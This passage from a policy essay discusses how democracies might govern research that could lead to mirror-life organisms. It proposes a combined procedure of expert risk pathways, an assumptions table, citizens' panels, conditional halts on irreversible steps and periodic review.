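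*A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (Kalra, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) goes further and calls secrecy "infeasible and destabilizing". The materials and skills already exist in many countries, and a secret programme could make rivals suspect that it was developing a weapon. In this case, openness about who is doing what serves caution as well as democracy, even if laboratories withhold some methods.

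An emergency leaves little time for an assembly. Under the American policy, officials can request an expedited review of potentially dangerous research if it is needed to respond to a declared emergency or is critical to national security. The public can do little to influence a decision at that point, but it could decide beforehand who may use emergency powers, on what evidence and for how long. For instance, a parliament might let a health agency close a laboratory at once but require a public hearing within 30 days.

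There is still time to make such rules for mirror life, though perhaps less than people thought. The 2024 group estimated that a mirror bacterium was at least a decade away. Earlier in 2026, researchers in Minnesota reported a synthetic cell that could copy its genome, grow and divide for a few generations. It was not fully alive, and they did not use mirror molecules, but The Straits Times article presents it as a sign that scientists are learning to assemble the parts of a cell.

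People abroad would bear the risk of a release without having voted on the research. A global assembly could hear from some of them, and treaties could give their governments a formal role. People not yet born cannot take part. The Japanese town of Yahaba has asked some residents to deliberate as if they were living in 2060. This may broaden the discussion, but they are still guessing what their descendants will want. A safer way to respect future people is to leave them a choice. If the present generation decides not to create mirror life, a later one can reconsider, but if a mirror bacterium had spread through the soil, a later generation might be unable to remove it.

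A majority of the public might also want to take catastrophic risks. Cremer and Kemp think this unlikely, citing surveys that found little public support for using nuclear weapons and strong support for action on climate change. NASA's 2014 forums offer some support for their view, since participants wanted more protection from asteroids. The Federation of American Scientists thinks the forums helped lead to the creation of the agency's planetary defence office. But in a 2017 study by Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino, most Americans surveyed approved of a hypothetical nuclear attack that would kill two million Iranian civilians to save 20,000 American soldiers.

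One safeguard is to make irreversible steps harder to approve than to stop. Suppose a scientific board and a citizens' panel each have a 10% chance of approving a dangerous experiment. If both must agree, and their mistakes are independent, the chance falls to 1%. But this rule would also block more safe experiments. If each body wrongly rejects 20% of them, requiring both to agree would block 36%. That may be acceptable for preventing an irreversible catastrophe, but it would be far too many for ordinary research on mirror molecules.

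The hardest case is a single laboratory that ignores everyone else. If 20 laboratories could create a mirror organism and each had a 5% chance of going ahead, the chance that at least one would do so is about 64%. Even if rules and persuasion reduced each laboratory's chance to 1%, the chance that at least one would go ahead would still be about 18%. Ruslan Medzhitov, an immunologist who helped write the technical report, told the American Association of Immunologists that "everyone needs to agree on how to proceed" (AAI, 2025).

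A vote in one country cannot achieve that. Governments can make it harder to act alone by screening orders for synthetic DNA and RNA and by monitoring the few laboratories with the necessary skills. Kalra and colleagues want the United States to work with other scientific powers, especially China, and to promise never to develop mirror life even if it suspects others of doing so. The United States would give up little by making this promise if the warning is right, because a mirror bacterium could kill the people who made it as easily as their enemies. But a government that believed it could control the organism might still want it as a weapon. Restraint therefore depends partly on convincing all sides of the biological danger, which makes shared research on it especially valuable.

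### A combined procedure for mirror life: a synthesis

The following procedure, which no single author proposes, combines the National Research Council's process, Stirling's view of precaution, and Cremer and Kemp's demand that analysts state their assumptions.

Specialists begin by describing the physical steps that could lead to catastrophe. Someone would have to build a working mirror cell, and the cell would have to escape, find food, survive its competitors and infect living things. Specialists should give the evidence for each step and say who disagrees. They can test some steps without creating an organism, for example by exposing animals to mirror molecules and observing their immune response.

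Next, analysts and people who know the laboratories list the social assumptions in the estimate and note whether the estimate would rise or fall if each one were wrong.

| Assumption | If it is wrong | Estimated risk |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratories would follow containment rules | An escape becomes more likely | Rises |
| Only a few rich institutions could afford the work | More people could attempt it | Rises |
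| Governments would not seek it as a weapon | Secret programmes become more likely | Rises |
| Scientists would continue towards a mirror cell despite the warning | Fewer people would try | Falls |
| Nobody would notice an escape in time | A small release might be contained | Falls |

Putting numbers on the pathway shows which assumptions matter most. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 10% chance that someone will create a mirror bacterium this century, a 20% chance that it would then escape, and a 5% chance that an escape would cause a global catastrophe. The total risk is 0.1%, or 1 in 1,000. If the chance of escape were 60%, the total would be 0.3%. If it were still 20%, but experiments on immunity lowered the estimated chance that an escape would cause a catastrophe to 0.5%, the total would be 0.01%. Analysts should publish the whole range and the reasons for it.

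Citizens' panels in several countries would then deliberate on what is acceptable. They would need to hear from patients who might benefit from mirror medicines as well as from scientists who fear mirror cells. They should also be able to consider giving up the goal. Elected governments would decide, and would explain publicly where they departed from the panels' advice.

Meanwhile, laboratories would hold back from irreversible steps until they had met agreed conditions. Creating a mirror cell is clearly irreversible. It is disputed whether making a mirror ribosome is, so a temporary halt on that work would give specialists time to study how far it is from a living cell. The conditions should include the evidence needed to end the halt and who would judge it. For a complete organism, independent groups might have to show that immune systems and natural predators could control it, and a scientific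 board and an international public body might both have to approve its creation. Research on mirror molecules would continue.

Governments would review the conditions on a fixed schedule, perhaps every two years, and immediately after a major discovery. Good evidence that animals can fight off mirror bacteria would be a reason to relax them. Governments would have reason to tighten them if mirror proteins became much cheaper to make, even before anyone had tried to build a mirror cell.
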